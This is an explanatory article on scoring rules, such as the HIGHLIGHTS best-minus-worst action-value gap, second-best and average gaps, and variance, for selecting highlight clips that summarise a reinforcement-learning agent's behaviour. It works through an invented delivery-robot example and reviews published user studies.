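# State Importance and Interestingness Measures for Selecting Agent Highlights

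## Agents, action values and the problem of choosing what to show

State importance and interestingness measures are scoring rules for choosing a few moments of a trained agent's behaviour to show a person. The agents come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to take actions that bring in reward. Such programs play video games, steer simulated cars and control robots. Their decision rules are often neural networks that nobody can read directly, and the agents encounter far more situations than anyone could watch, so researchers cut the behaviour down to a short reel of clips.

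Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018), in *Agent Strategy Summarization*, set out the general problem and gave three situations where a person would need such a summary: choosing between rival agents, working alongside one, and deciding how much autonomy to grant it. An overall performance figure is of limited help in any of these. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, give the example of a passenger who learns that a driverless car has driven more than a million miles without an accident, but still cannot tell which situations the car cannot handle.

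The literature on summarising an agent's policy is fairly small. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and counted 29 that do this. Thirteen of those use sequences of states and eight use single "critical" states, which different papers define differently. The search stopped at 2024, so the count is probably a little low by now.

### States, actions and values

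The standard model of an agent acting in an environment is the Markov decision process. At each discrete time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, the state *s*, and takes an action *a*. The environment then returns a number, the reward *r*, and a new state *s′*. The reward function R(s, a) gives the reward, and the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) give the probability of each possible next state.

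"Markov" means that a state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future (Sutton and Barto, 2018, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*). One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office, where the state is just the battery level, high or low. The robot earns 1 for each can and loses 3 if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. A person watching this robot on video would see the cans and the corridors but not the battery level, which is the entire state. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, treat this as a separate problem. Their framework has one component for extracting states, another for representing them in a way people can understand, and a third for the interface. Importance and interestingness measures belong to the first component, and even a good measure may not help the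 viewer if the extracted states are represented poorly.

The agent's policy, π, is the rule that gives its action in each state. It may name a single action, or it may give a probability π(a | s) for every action available. Policy and environment together produce a trajectory, a run of consecutive states with the actions taken in them. If p₀ is the distribution of starting states, the probability of a particular trajectory is

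p₀(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

How often a state occurs therefore depends on the agent as well as the environment, so a robot that never takes the stairs will have no footage of itself on them.

Reward arrives step by step, and what matters to the agent's training is the total from now on, with later rewards counting for less. This total is the return:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

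The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning*: with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at the end of a task is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17, so discounting favours the quicker route. Discounting also limits how far ahead the values take rewards into account. By Murphy's rule of thumb, γ = 0.95 with ten steps per second gives a horizon of about two seconds. If a wrong turn leads to a penalty of 100 twenty seconds later, the penalty lowers the value of the turn by less than 0.01 at this discount, and a highlight measure built on such values will give the turn almost no weight.

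Two kinds of expected return do most of the work in what follows. The state value is the return to expect from a state when the agent follows its policy:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

The action value, or Q-value, is the return to expect from taking a given action first and following the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

The state value is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action: V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a), summed over the actions. The definition of Q allows for one departure from the policy, after which the agent follows the policy again. A very low action value therefore describes a mistake that the agent would not recover from by following its usual policy.

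Nobody hands the agent these numbers. The simplest way to get them, which Sutton and Barto describe, is to average the returns that actually followed each action in each state. The average converges on the true value as the number of tries goes to infinity. An action that the agent has hardly ever taken in some state leaves little to average, which is awkward for any measure that looks at the actions the agent avoids. Another common method, Q-learning, corrects the estimate after every step:

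Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here η is a small learning rate and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. Q-learning estimates the action values of the best possible policy. If an agent always takes its highest-valued action, these values equal those of its own policy once learning has converged, but the two may differ before then.

The level of a value means little by itself. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward raises every value by c/(1 − γ) and leaves the differences between them unchanged. Multiplying every reward by ten makes every difference ten times larger without changing what the agent ought to do, so a threshold such as "a gap of more than 5" makes sense only for one scale of rewards.

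### A delivery robot

An invented example will help to compare the measures. A robot carries parcels around a building and has four actions in every state. Its log contains 1,000 visits spread over five states. The table lists the action values in each state from highest to lowest, so the first column may refer to different actions in different rows.

| State | Highest | Second | Third | Lowest | Visits |
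|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: open corridor | 10 | 9.8 | 9.7 | 9.5 | 600 |
| B: beside a stairwell | 8 | 7.9 | 7.8 | −40 | 250 |
| C: narrow bridge | 9 | −20 | −20 | −20 | 40 |
| D: fork between two routes | 12 | 6 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 100 |
| E: jammed lift | −30 | −30 | −30 | −30 | 10 |

In the corridor, the robot's choice of action hardly matters. Beside the stairwell, three actions are fine and the fourth sends it down the stairs. On the bridge, only one action keeps it from falling off. At the fork, one route is clearly better, though the others still get the parcel delivered. In the jammed lift, every action leads to the same bad outcome. If the robot always takes its highest-valued action, the state value in each row equals the first number. If a policy with the same action values instead took the best action at the fork nine times in ten and the second-best otherwise, the fork's state value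 would be 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 6 = 11.4.

The values in the table are correct by stipulation. A real robot would have only estimates.

### Choosing trajectories

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, gave the selection problem the form that much later work starts from. Given records of an agent's runs, choose a set

T = ⟨t₁, …, tₖ⟩

of k trajectories, each made up of l consecutive states and the actions taken in them. The number k is a budget. It stands for the time and attention that a person can spare. In their own experiments k was 5 and l was 40, so a viewer saw 200 time steps in all.

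They use trajectories rather than single states, pointing out that a second of footage from a self-driving car tells a viewer very little. Longer clips give more context, but fewer of them fit in the same viewing time. In their 2019 paper, Amir and colleagues instead state the problem in terms of k single state-action pairs. They also give an alternative without a fixed budget, where the goal is to find the smallest summary that meets some guarantee, such as coverage of the state space.

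Even a short log allows an enormous number of summaries. A single run of 1,000 steps contains 961 different 40-step clips, and there are about 6.8 trillion ways to choose five of them if clips may overlap. Amir and Amir's definition fixes the size and shape of a summary but not what makes one summary better than another. One option is to define an explicit objective. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) look for the k state-action pairs from which a model of the viewer could best reconstruct the agent's policy. The more common option is to score each state on its own and build the summary from the scores.

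### Score, selection rule and viewer's task

Discussions of highlights tend to run three decisions together, and it pays to keep them apart.

The score is a number assigned to a state. An importance score measures how much the choice of action in that state affects the agent's expected reward, for instance by taking the gap between the best and worst actions. An interestingness score may measure something else, such as how rarely the agent encounters the state.

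The selection rule uses the scores to choose a set of visits, and the obvious rule is to take the k highest. In the delivery robot's log, every state has at least ten visits, and any score that depends only on the state is the same for every visit to that state. With k = 5, the five chosen visits therefore all show the same place, unless two states tie or a further rule keeps clips apart in time. Real environments seldom repeat a state exactly, but they contain many near-repeats, which have much the same effect. Improving the score cannot fix this, because variety is a property of the whole set rather than of any single visit.

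Huang and colleagues used the selection rule to avoid showing similar states. They recorded 10,000 time steps of a simulated car, kept the 10% of states with the highest scores, grouped those into ten clusters of similar states and showed the highest-scoring state from each cluster. Their comparison group saw states drawn at random, apparently without clustering. If so, the comparison changed both the score and the selection rule, so either could explain an advantage for the highlighted states.

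The viewer's task is what the person has to do after watching. Amir and Amir showed people clips of two agents playing a version of Pac-Man and asked which one they would like to play on their behalf, with a ten-cent bonus for picking the better player. Lage and colleagues asked people to predict an agent's action in states that the summary had left out. In the driving study by Huang and colleagues, people said how likely they would be to take control from the car in each of a series of traffic situations.

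A summary that suits one of these tasks may be poor for another. If a building manager has to choose between two delivery robots that both cross the narrow bridge safely, clips of the bridge don't help, however serious a mistake there would be. Amir and colleagues therefore suggest showing states in which rival agents act differently. If the manager instead has to predict the robot's next move at a randomly chosen moment, six questions in ten will concern the open corridor, where the four actions are worth nearly the same and the manager can't use common sense to guess which one the robot will take. A supervisor ready to press the stop button has little reason to care about the corridor. A study's evidence that a score "works" therefore applies to only one task, and usually to only one selection rule.

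### The first minutes and random clips

The two usual baselines for evaluating a score are the opening stretch of the agent's run and a random sample of clips from it.

People watch an agent from the start when nobody has selected highlights for them. This requires no action values or access to the agent's workings. Amir and Amir used the first k trajectories as a baseline because this resembles a person watching until they run out of time. But much of the footage may be dull (their example is a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour), viewers may give up or stop paying attention, and anything that tends to happen late in a run never appears.

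Random clips remove the bias towards the beginning. They also make for a cleaner experiment, because the score can be removed without changing the number or length of the clips. On average, they show whatever the agent does most. In the delivery robot's log, a clip centred on a random visit has a 60% chance of being centred on the corridor and a 4% chance of being centred on the bridge. With five such clips, the chance that none is centred on the bridge is about 82%, and the chance that none is centred on the jammed lift is about 95%. In about 44% of random summaries, all five clips would be centred on the corridor or the stairwell.

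How effective a highlight method looks depends heavily on the baseline. In Amir and Amir's first experiment, with 40 participants, the odds of picking the better Pac-Man player were about 12 times higher with selected highlights than with the opening trajectories, but only 2.4 times higher than with random ones. The opening clips did worst in the comparison between the weakest and strongest players, which should have been the easiest. Judging by participants' comments, the strongest player took more risks early on, and people saw this as bad play.

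Huang and colleagues found something closer to the reverse. People who watched one continuous minute of driving tended to favour the better of two cars, though not consistently, while those who saw random states rated the two about equally. These differences were not statistically reliable, but they may have arisen because continuous driving supplies context that isolated states lack. In the Pac-Man study, by contrast, both baselines consisted of clips of the same length.

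Random clips show events in roughly their true proportions, while selected highlights do not. A viewer who sees five near-disasters in five highlights may conclude that the agent is often close to disaster, even though the clips came from a handful of moments in a thousand. Amir and Amir noticed that participants sometimes justified their choice of player by a single event, and they recommend that a summary also include how likely each situation is.

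## The gap between the best and the worst action

Amir and Amir wanted a summary to show the moments when a wrong move would be expensive. Their importance score is the highest action value in a state minus the lowest:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The maximum and the minimum both run over the actions available in s. If every action brings the same expected return, the score is zero. For the delivery robot it gives this ranking:

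| State | Highest | Lowest | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: beside a stairwell | 8 | −40 | 48 |
| C: narrow bridge | 9 | −20 | 29 |
| D: fork between two routes | 12 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| A: open corridor | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| E: jammed lift | −30 | −30 | 0 |

The stairwell ranks above the bridge, even though three of the stairwell's four actions are safe and only one of the bridge's is. The formula uses only the values of the best and worst actions in each state, so the number of other bad actions doesn't affect the ranking. The number of visits doesn't affect it either, and the corridor ranks fourth despite having 600 of the 1,000 visits.

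### A score borrowed from teaching

The formula predates its use for video clips. Saulières traces state importance to a doctoral thesis by Clouse (1996), *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, in which a learning agent could ask a more experienced one for advice. Clouse used the gap as a rough measure of the learner's confidence. The learner asked for help when the gap was small, on the reasoning that a learner whose actions all look about equally good doesn't know which to take.

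In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) let the teacher decide when to give advice and reversed the rule. Their teacher is an agent that has already mastered the task. It watches a beginner and can recommend an action only a fixed number of times, partly because Torrey and Taylor hoped to teach human students eventually, and people have limited patience. Under "importance advising", the teacher gives advice whenever the gap in its own action values, not the student's, reaches a threshold. The two rules are opposite but compatible. A beginner's values may be close together because it has learned little, while an expert's are close together because the choice doesn't matter.

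Using the gap to decide when to give advice helped modestly. In Pac-Man, the teacher could give 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. When teacher and student used the same learning method and the same description of the game, importance advising produced slightly faster learning than early advising, which gives all the advice at the start. When they used different learning methods, the advantage was statistically reliable in only one of the two pairings. When the teacher had a cruder description of the game than the student, neither kind of advice was reliably better than no advice. Torrey and Taylor reported results for the best of ten thresholds for each pair of agents. Early advising has no threshold to tune, so the comparison slightly favors importance advising.

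Advice worked better when the teacher saved it for important states where the student was about to make a mistake. Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016) found the same in Pac-Man in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*. When the teacher corrected the student only where the gap exceeded 200 points, the student averaged 3,056 points after 200 training games, compared with 2,688 under the next-best rule.

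Ofra Amir co-wrote both that paper and *HIGHLIGHTS*, and both use the same game and describe it with the same seven features. In the teaching work, the values came from an expert, and Amir, Kamar and colleagues expected a student's own estimates to be too noisy for picking the right moments. In a highlight summary, however, the values that determine which moments people see come from the agent being shown, which is a problem if that agent is poorly trained.

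### How HIGHLIGHTS builds a summary

A teacher can't take back advice, so it needs a threshold for deciding when a state is important enough. In Torrey and Taylor's Pac-Man experiments, the best threshold ranged from 20 to 250, depending on the pair of agents. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm needs only a ranking, not a threshold, because it can replace a clip in the summary when it finds a better one.

In each of Amir and Amir's five 40-state clips, ten states come after the key state, meaning the state that earned the clip its place. The algorithm runs 50 simulated games and takes a break of 50 states after each key state. At every time step it does the following:

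1. The agent acts. The algorithm adds the state and action to a running list of the latest 40, removing the oldest entry if the list is full.
2. If the break counter is above zero, it goes down by one.
3. The algorithm computes I(s) from the agent's action values.
4. If exactly ten states have followed the last key state, the running list becomes that state's clip.
5. If the counter is at zero, and either the summary has fewer than five clips or I(s) exceeds the lowest importance in it, the current state becomes a key state. A full summary loses its lowest-scoring clip to make room. The counter goes back to 50.

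A finished clip therefore has 29 states of lead-up, the key state and ten states of aftermath.

The break prevents clips from overlapping, but it also makes the algorithm skip the 49 states after a key state, however important they are, because step 5 requires the counter to be at zero. Suppose the delivery robot's summary is full and its weakest clip shows the corridor, with a score of 0.5. The robot reaches the fork, which scores 6.5, and the fork's clip replaces the corridor's. Twenty steps later, the robot passes the stairwell, which scores 48, but the counter is at 30, so the algorithm doesn't add a clip of it. The fork's clip doesn't show the stairwell either, because it ended ten steps earlier. If the robot had reached the stairwell within ten steps of the fork, viewers would have seen it, but the clip would still have a score of 6.5 and would be among the first to be replaced by a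 higher-scoring one.

As a result, HIGHLIGHTS doesn't quite return the five most important moments. If importance rises step by step towards a peak, the algorithm takes the first state that beats the current minimum and misses the peak, which falls inside the break. The problem is worst at the start of the first game. Because the summary is still empty, the algorithm accepts the first state whatever its score, then the 51st, 101st, 151st and 201st, and never considers the other states in the first 250 steps.

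Over 50 games this probably does little harm to recurring situations, since one missed the first time will come up again, but a rare event may occur only once. Amir and Amir chose to build the summary during play to save memory and running time, and so that the algorithm could run while an agent is still learning. They note that an offline version would be easy to make. It could score every state first, then pick states from the highest score down, applying the break only around those already picked. Games in this version of Pac-Man last at most 2,000 steps, so 50 of them yield no more than 100,000 scores to sort.

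The pseudo-code has two smaller oddities that matter for reimplementation. Amir and Amir describe the 50-state break as the minimum distance between two clips, but the counter measures from key state to key state, which can leave as few as ten states between clips. The pseudo-code also never empties the running list when a game ends. If it were followed literally, a clip whose key state comes just before Pac-Man's death would continue into the next game, though the working program presumably handled this.

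### Choosing the better Pac-Man player

Amir and Amir first tested the method on Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pellets while being chased by four ghosts. Ordinary pellets are worth 10 points. Power pellets are worth 50 and briefly let the player eat the ghosts for 200 points each. Amir and Amir trained three agents. The one trained for 200 episodes averaged 2,262 points, the one trained for 400 averaged 2,732, and the one trained for 2,000 averaged 3,826.

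The 40 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person saw every pair of agents three times, once in highlights, once in clips from the opening of play and once in random clips. The videos left out the running score, so people had to judge the play itself. Both baselines had the same enforced break as the highlights, so only the choice of clips differed.

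Highlights helped people pick the better agent, with odds ratios of 12.09 against opening clips and 2.38 against random ones. These aren't ratios of success rates. If, say, 60% of people had chosen correctly with random clips, an odds ratio of 2.38 would raise that to about 78%. By the convention that Amir and Amir follow, 12.09 is a large effect and 2.38 a small one. (The p-value they print for the second, 0.001, doesn't fit the test statistic beside it, which corresponds to about 0.008. The difference is significant either way.)

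Highlights did significantly better than opening clips in all three pairings of agents, but significantly better than random clips in only one, the 400-episode agent against the 2,000-episode agent. Amir and Amir argue that the two weakest agents play too much alike for any summary to separate them easily, while the weakest and strongest differ so much that random clips are enough. That is plausible, but the sample was also small, with 40 people judging each pairing once per method, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage. A second experiment, with 48 people, found an advantage over random clips in all three pairings.

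The three agents also played the same game and learned by the same method, differing only in training time. Different participants could see different random clips, but everyone seems to have seen the same highlights of a given agent. If so, the results for highlights come from just three videos.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the one pairing where highlights clearly beat random clips, viewers were no more confident with highlights. Of the other two pairings, viewers were more confident with random clips in one and with highlights in the other. Amir and Amir give both results the same label, apparently by mistake, so it is unclear which is which. They suspect that people who see a short summary think it is sufficient because they don't know what it left out.

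In ratings of helpfulness, people preferred highlights on average, but the preference was statistically reliable only for the strongest agent. Its highlights showed it luring ghosts, eating a power pellet and then eating the ghosts. The opening clips showed none of this, and only some of the random clips did. A weak agent has fewer skills to show, and its action values may also be less accurate.

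*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) also found that participants' preferences did not match their accuracy. It compared summaries written by a language model with clips from a version of HIGHLIGHTS that favours variety. Of 192 participants, 75.5% thought the text was better for understanding the agent, but they did about equally well with either kind of summary when matching it to footage of the right agent.

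### Dangers, opportunities and dull stretches

A large gap can arise because the worst action is terrible, as when the agent is next to a hungry ghost, or because the best one is exceptionally good, as when an edible ghost is within reach. The score doesn't distinguish these cases. If the delivery robot had a state where one action was worth 50 and the rest 2, that state would score 48, the same as the stairwell.

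The score also does not depend on which action the agent chose. An agent that always takes its highest-valued action will, by its own estimate, do the right thing in every key state, so *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2019) describes the clips as representative of the agent's best performance. Amir and Amir compare their summaries to the videos that sports scouts prepare, but they say that scouts tend to pick successes, whereas they want to show the agent's behaviour whether or not it succeeds. Failures can still appear, because the agent's values may be wrong and because the ghosts move at random a fifth of the time and can spoil a sound decision within the ten states that follow. But the formula does not favour failures, and if the values are accurate and the environment is predictable, Sequeira and Gervasio's description is about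 right.

The summary leaves out hopeless situations. The jammed lift scores 0, as would a stretch of floor where every action was equally good, even though a building manager would probably want to hear about the lift first. The summary might still include the moment when the robot decides to enter the lift, provided that the robot's values reflect the risk and it had a better alternative. If the lift jams without warning, there may be no such moment.

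The highlights also leave out routine behaviour, which can matter. The corridor's gap is only 0.5, but the robot is there 600 times. Ignoring discounting and any change in where the robot goes next, taking the worst action on every visit would reduce the return by 300, more than six times the 48 lost through one wrong action at the stairwell. I(s) measures the effect of a single departure from the policy, so the highlights never include a fault that does little harm each time but is constantly repeated.

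A high score also doesn't guarantee that the mistake would lead to visibly different behavior. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) describes a method that shows viewers the agent's actual path next to the one it would have followed after a different action. Choosing states by their differences in action value proved unsuitable for this method, because the agents had such a strong incentive to return to their original route after a single departure that the two paths were almost identical. The effect depends on the environment, since some mistakes, such as a robot falling down the stairs, prevent the agent from simply returning to its route.

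### Doorways and other subgoals

People often describe a route by its intermediate goals, such as getting to the door or fetching the key. The best-minus-worst gap has no particular tendency to find these. Take a maze where the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. At d steps from the goal, discounting by γ makes a correct move worth γ^(d−1). A step backwards adds two steps to the journey and is worth γ^(d+1), so the gap is

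γ^(d−1) × (1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.99, the gap is about 0.017 fifteen steps from the goal and 0.020 right next to it. The ranking depends only on distance to the goal, so HIGHLIGHTS would fill the summary with the last few steps before it. A doorway halfway along gets no extra importance, although every route between the two rooms goes through it.

Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, look for the doorways directly. They first group states into clusters whose members the policy tends to move between. Within each cluster they then pick "strategic states", g₁ to gₘ, that maximise

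Σ C(gᵢ) − λ Σ L(gᵢ, gⱼ)

C(gᵢ) counts how many of the most probable paths out of the cluster pass through gᵢ. L(gᵢ, gⱼ) measures the probability of the most likely path between two chosen states, in whichever direction is more probable. Subtracting it keeps the chosen states apart. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. The calculation does not use action values. In a four-room maze, the clusters matched the rooms almost exactly, and the strategic states were the doors.

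Luss and colleagues also tried the best-minus-worst gap on a small Pac-Man game. They trained one policy, EAT, to eat all the food and another, HUNT, to eat the ghost. Neither policy came with action values, so they estimated each value by adding the immediate reward to the expected value of the next state. Under EAT, the states with the largest gaps had Pac-Man right beside the power pill. A wrong move there incurred a penalty for eating the pill, but the policy was trying to avoid the pill anyway. Under HUNT, the largest gaps came close to the ghost, where moving in one direction risked Pac-Man being eaten. In the strategic states, Pac-Man was eating food under EAT. Under HUNT, it was closing in on the ghost after taking the pill, or keeping away from the pill while the ghost was near it.

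Luss and colleagues conclude that important states aren't necessarily states to aim for. That seems right, but they compare the two on only a few example boards, and nobody tested the comparison on people. Their user study, with 32 usable responses, compared strategic states with a display of decision-tree rules. Participants could tell EAT from HUNT more often with the strategic states, and marked fewer than 5% of those explanations as unclear, compared with more than a quarter of the rule displays. The study didn't include highlights, which quite possibly would have done well too, because watching Pac-Man turn away from a pill directly ahead is a strong hint that it isn't hunting ghosts.

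### An action nobody would take

Amir and Amir raise a more basic objection to their own formula. When an agent has many possible actions, the worst may be one that no agent would ever consider, yet its value is one of the two used to calculate the score.

Giving the delivery robot one more action shows how much this can distort the ranking. Suppose it can also throw its parcel out of the nearest window, an action worth −100 in every state. The importance of the fork becomes 112, the corridor 110, the bridge 109, the stairwell 108 and the jammed lift 70. The stairwell has fallen from first place to fourth, and the corridor has risen from fourth to second. The robot's policy hasn't changed, because it would never choose the new action. Since the lowest value is now the same in every state, the ranking depends only on the highest value, and the summary shows where the robot's expected return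 is high instead of where its choices matter.

Adding an action can widen the gap or leave it unchanged but can never narrow it, so the problem tends to grow with the number of actions. The gap also depends on how the programmer defines the actions. A robot arm with hundreds of possible motor settings will nearly always have one that would smash whatever it is holding.

Amir and Amir suggest replacing the gap with the variance of the action values or with a measure of regret, the loss from failing to take the best action. They also consider combining the importance values of several agents, so that the measure doesn't depend on a single agent's judgement. Their own experiments barely tested the objection, because Ms. Pac-Man has at most four moves in any state, and the worst is often a step towards a ghost, which a poor player might well take. Their results are therefore weak evidence about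 agents with hundreds of actions.

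## Gaps measured against the second-best or the average action

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, met the problem of the never-taken action when they adapted HIGHLIGHTS to the Atari version of Pac-Man. The Atari controller allows nine actions instead of four, and some of them overlap. In many states, "left" and "up-left" move Pac-Man the same way. Two of their three agents turned out to be clearly biased against certain actions, so the lowest of the nine values may be low merely because the agent had hardly tried that action. They therefore compared the best action with the runner-up:

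I(s) = max Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a)

Huang and colleagues had earlier used the average over all |A| available actions, including the best one:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σ Q(s, a)

A further option is the variance of the action values, which has no special place for the best action and measures how widely the values spread around their mean. Here are all four scores for the delivery robot:

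| State | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best | Best minus average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: open corridor | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| B: beside a stairwell | 48 | 0.1 | 12.08 | 430 |
| C: narrow bridge | 29 | 29 | 21.75 | 158 |
| D: fork between two routes | 6.5 | 6 | 4.65 | 7.2 |
| E: jammed lift | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The stairwell ranks first of the five under best-minus-worst but fourth under best-minus-second-best, below even the open corridor. Both columns use the same robot and values.

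### What one mistake costs

An action's loss is the best action's value minus its own. If the robot always takes its best action, the loss is the return it would give up by taking that action once and then going back to its policy. The losses of the three wrong actions are 0.1, 0.2 and 48 beside the stairwell, and 29 each on the bridge.

Best-minus-worst is the largest loss the robot could take from a wrong action. Best-minus-second-best is the smallest such loss, so it picks out states where only one action is acceptable. Best-minus-average is the expected loss if the robot picks at random from all the actions, including the best one. Beside the stairwell, three random picks in four do almost no harm, so the expected loss is about 12, compared with a largest loss of 48.

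A building manager worried about accidents would want to see the stairwell, but highlights chosen by the second-best gap would leave it out. The bridge is more useful for judging whether the robot can do anything difficult, since nearly any behaviour gets the robot past the stairwell.

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, extend the random-action reading to several mistakes in a row. Their "true criticality" is the expected discounted reward that the agent loses if it acts at random for n steps from time t and then resumes its policy:

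c(t, n; π) = E[return under π] − E[return under π with n random actions from t]

For n = 1 and an agent that always takes its best action, this equals best-minus-average. With larger n, the action values of a single state are no longer enough to compute it, because the second random action starts from whatever state the first one led to. In the corridor, one random action lowers the robot's expected return by 0.25, but ten in a row could take it to the stairwell.

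If the policy is partly random, best-minus-average slightly overstates the loss from a random action. At the fork, a robot that takes the second-best route one time in ten has a state value of 11.4, so a random action lowers its expected return by 11.4 − 7.35 = 4.05 rather than 4.65.

All these losses assume that the agent returns to its own policy afterwards. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) gives a counterexample in which a person plays Pac-Man with occasional hints from a far-sighted agent. People tend to play fast action games for short-term survival, and a hinted move may help only a player who carries out the rest of the agent's plan. Similarly, a state can have a large gap because of an opening that only this agent knows how to use, and a viewer of the highlights who imagines playing on from there may see nothing special in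 it.

### Variance

Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, derive the variance score from a question about uncertainty: how much does choosing an action narrow down the return? They start with the variance of the return before the action is known and subtract the variance that remains, on average, once it is known:

Var[G | s] − E[Var[G | s, a]] = Var[Q(s, a)]

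The score gives every action equal weight, and states in the top 10% count as critical. Luck that no action could remove, such as a ghost's random turn, cancels out. In a maze divided by a column of cliffs with one gap, the score peaked in the gap. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a moving paddle, the score was high when the paddle had to move to meet the ball and fell once a hit was certain.

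They used the score mainly for training. An agent that mostly stopped experimenting in critical states learned the shortest path through the maze in a median of 6,450 steps, compared with 22,815 for an ordinary learner. This is decent evidence that the score finds states where a wrong action does damage. They didn't test whether people learn anything from seeing those states.

Variance is the same whether one action is terrible and the rest are good or one is good and the rest are terrible, but the gap between the best action and the average is not. With four actions, three of equal value and one that differs by g, the gap is g/4 if the odd action is worse and 3g/4 if it is better. This is why the bridge overtakes the stairwell in one column of the table but not the other.

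Having many harmless actions lowers both best-minus-average and the variance. Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car on a straight, empty road. A sudden turn would put it into a wall, but most actions make little difference, so the variance might be low. If 99 actions were equally good and one were worth 48 less, best-minus-average would be 0.48 and the variance about 23. With only three good actions and the same bad one, they would be 12 and 432. Best-minus-worst would be 48 in both cases.

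They suggest refining the measure by weighting each action by the probability that the agent takes it, which they think may be closer to what people regard as critical. The weighted score changes as the agent improves, which they see as an advantage because a three-point shot matters more to a professional basketball player than to a novice who will probably miss. But the weighting can only work for policies that keep some randomness, since an agent that always takes its best action has a weighted variance of zero everywhere, on the bridge as well as in the corridor.

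### Adding, copying and splitting actions

Adding the parcel-throwing action from the previous section, worth −100 in every state, leaves the second-best column of the table unchanged. Best-minus-average still ranks the states in the same order, but most of the contrast between their scores is lost: the bridge now scores 39.2, the stairwell 31.3, the fork 26.1, the corridor 22.2 and the lift 14. A threshold of 10 used to separate the bridge and stairwell from the rest, but every state would now pass it.

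Variance gives the worst ranking. The corridor moves into first place with 1,927, ahead of the fork with 1,850 and the stairwell with 1,816, and the bridge drops to fourth with 1,344. Squaring gives the one absurd action enormous weight, and that action stands out most where the other actions are all good. Amir and Amir had suggested variance as a possible remedy for this weakness in their own formula, but it does not help in this example.

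Duplicate actions cause the opposite problem. Suppose two commands both take the robot safely across the bridge, each worth 9. The second-best gap falls from 29 to 0, so the summary omits the most demanding place in the building. Best-minus-worst stays at 29, best-minus-average falls only to 17.4, and the variance rises to 202. If every command had a duplicate, the second-best gap would be zero in every state, and the other three scores would not change.

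The second-best gap can be misleading when actions overlap, which is awkward for the Atari agents because overlapping actions were part of the reason for adopting it. If an agent has learned that "left" and "up-left" are equally good, a state where it must go left gets a score near zero. If it has neglected "up-left", the state may get a high score, but partly because the agent has learned so little about that action. One fix would be to merge actions that lead to the same next state before computing the gap. It is easy to check in a simulator which actions do.

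(There is also a trap in the definition. Huber and colleagues define the runner-up as the second-highest value in a set. A set contains each value once, so two exactly tied actions would count as one and the bridge would keep its 29. Learned estimates hardly ever tie exactly, so in practice the near-zero gap is the usual result.)

The same problem is most extreme with continuous actions. Suppose the robot steers across the bridge by choosing an angle, and each degree off the best line lowers the value by 1. The second-best gap is 10 if the programmer allows settings ten degrees apart, 1 if they are one degree apart, and 0.1 if they are a tenth of a degree apart, so the score reflects how finely the steering range was divided. The gap between the best and average actions stabilizes as the grid gets finer, although it still depends on the range of angles included in the average. Huang and colleagues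 recommend dividing a continuous range into discrete actions before computing this gap. For a simulated two-legged walker, Karino and colleagues estimated the variance from 1,000 actions drawn evenly from the permitted range.

### Comparing scores between agents

Changing the reward scale does not affect which five clips rank highest for a single agent, so a summary built from them stays the same. Scale matters when comparing agents, and it matters most for the variance, which grows with the square of the reward scale.

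*Value Alignment Verification* (2020) examines how a tester can check whether a robot shares the tester's values. Asking the robot for its critical states and comparing them with the tester's would be unreliable, because infinitely many reward functions lead to the same policy and the gaps between action values can be made arbitrarily large. The proposed heuristic finds critical states using the tester's action values and threshold, then checks whether the robot's action in each state is optimal under those values. This requires the tester's action values to be available beforehand.

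Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, compare agents by rescaling each one's values to run from 0 to 1:

Q′ = (Q − min Q) / (max Q − min Q)

The minimum and maximum cover all states and actions. The delivery robot's values go from −40 to 12, so its gap of 29 on the bridge becomes 0.56. Adding the parcel-throwing action more than doubles the range, so the same gap becomes 0.26. An action that nobody would take can therefore distort the comparison even when the gap is calculated without it.

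### Scoring whole trajectories

Some researchers score a whole trajectory instead of its key state. Amitai and Amir do this for pairs of agents. When two agents would act differently in a state, the method lets each follow its own policy for a fixed number of steps and then compares the states they have reached:

importance = |V(end of first path) − V(end of second path)|

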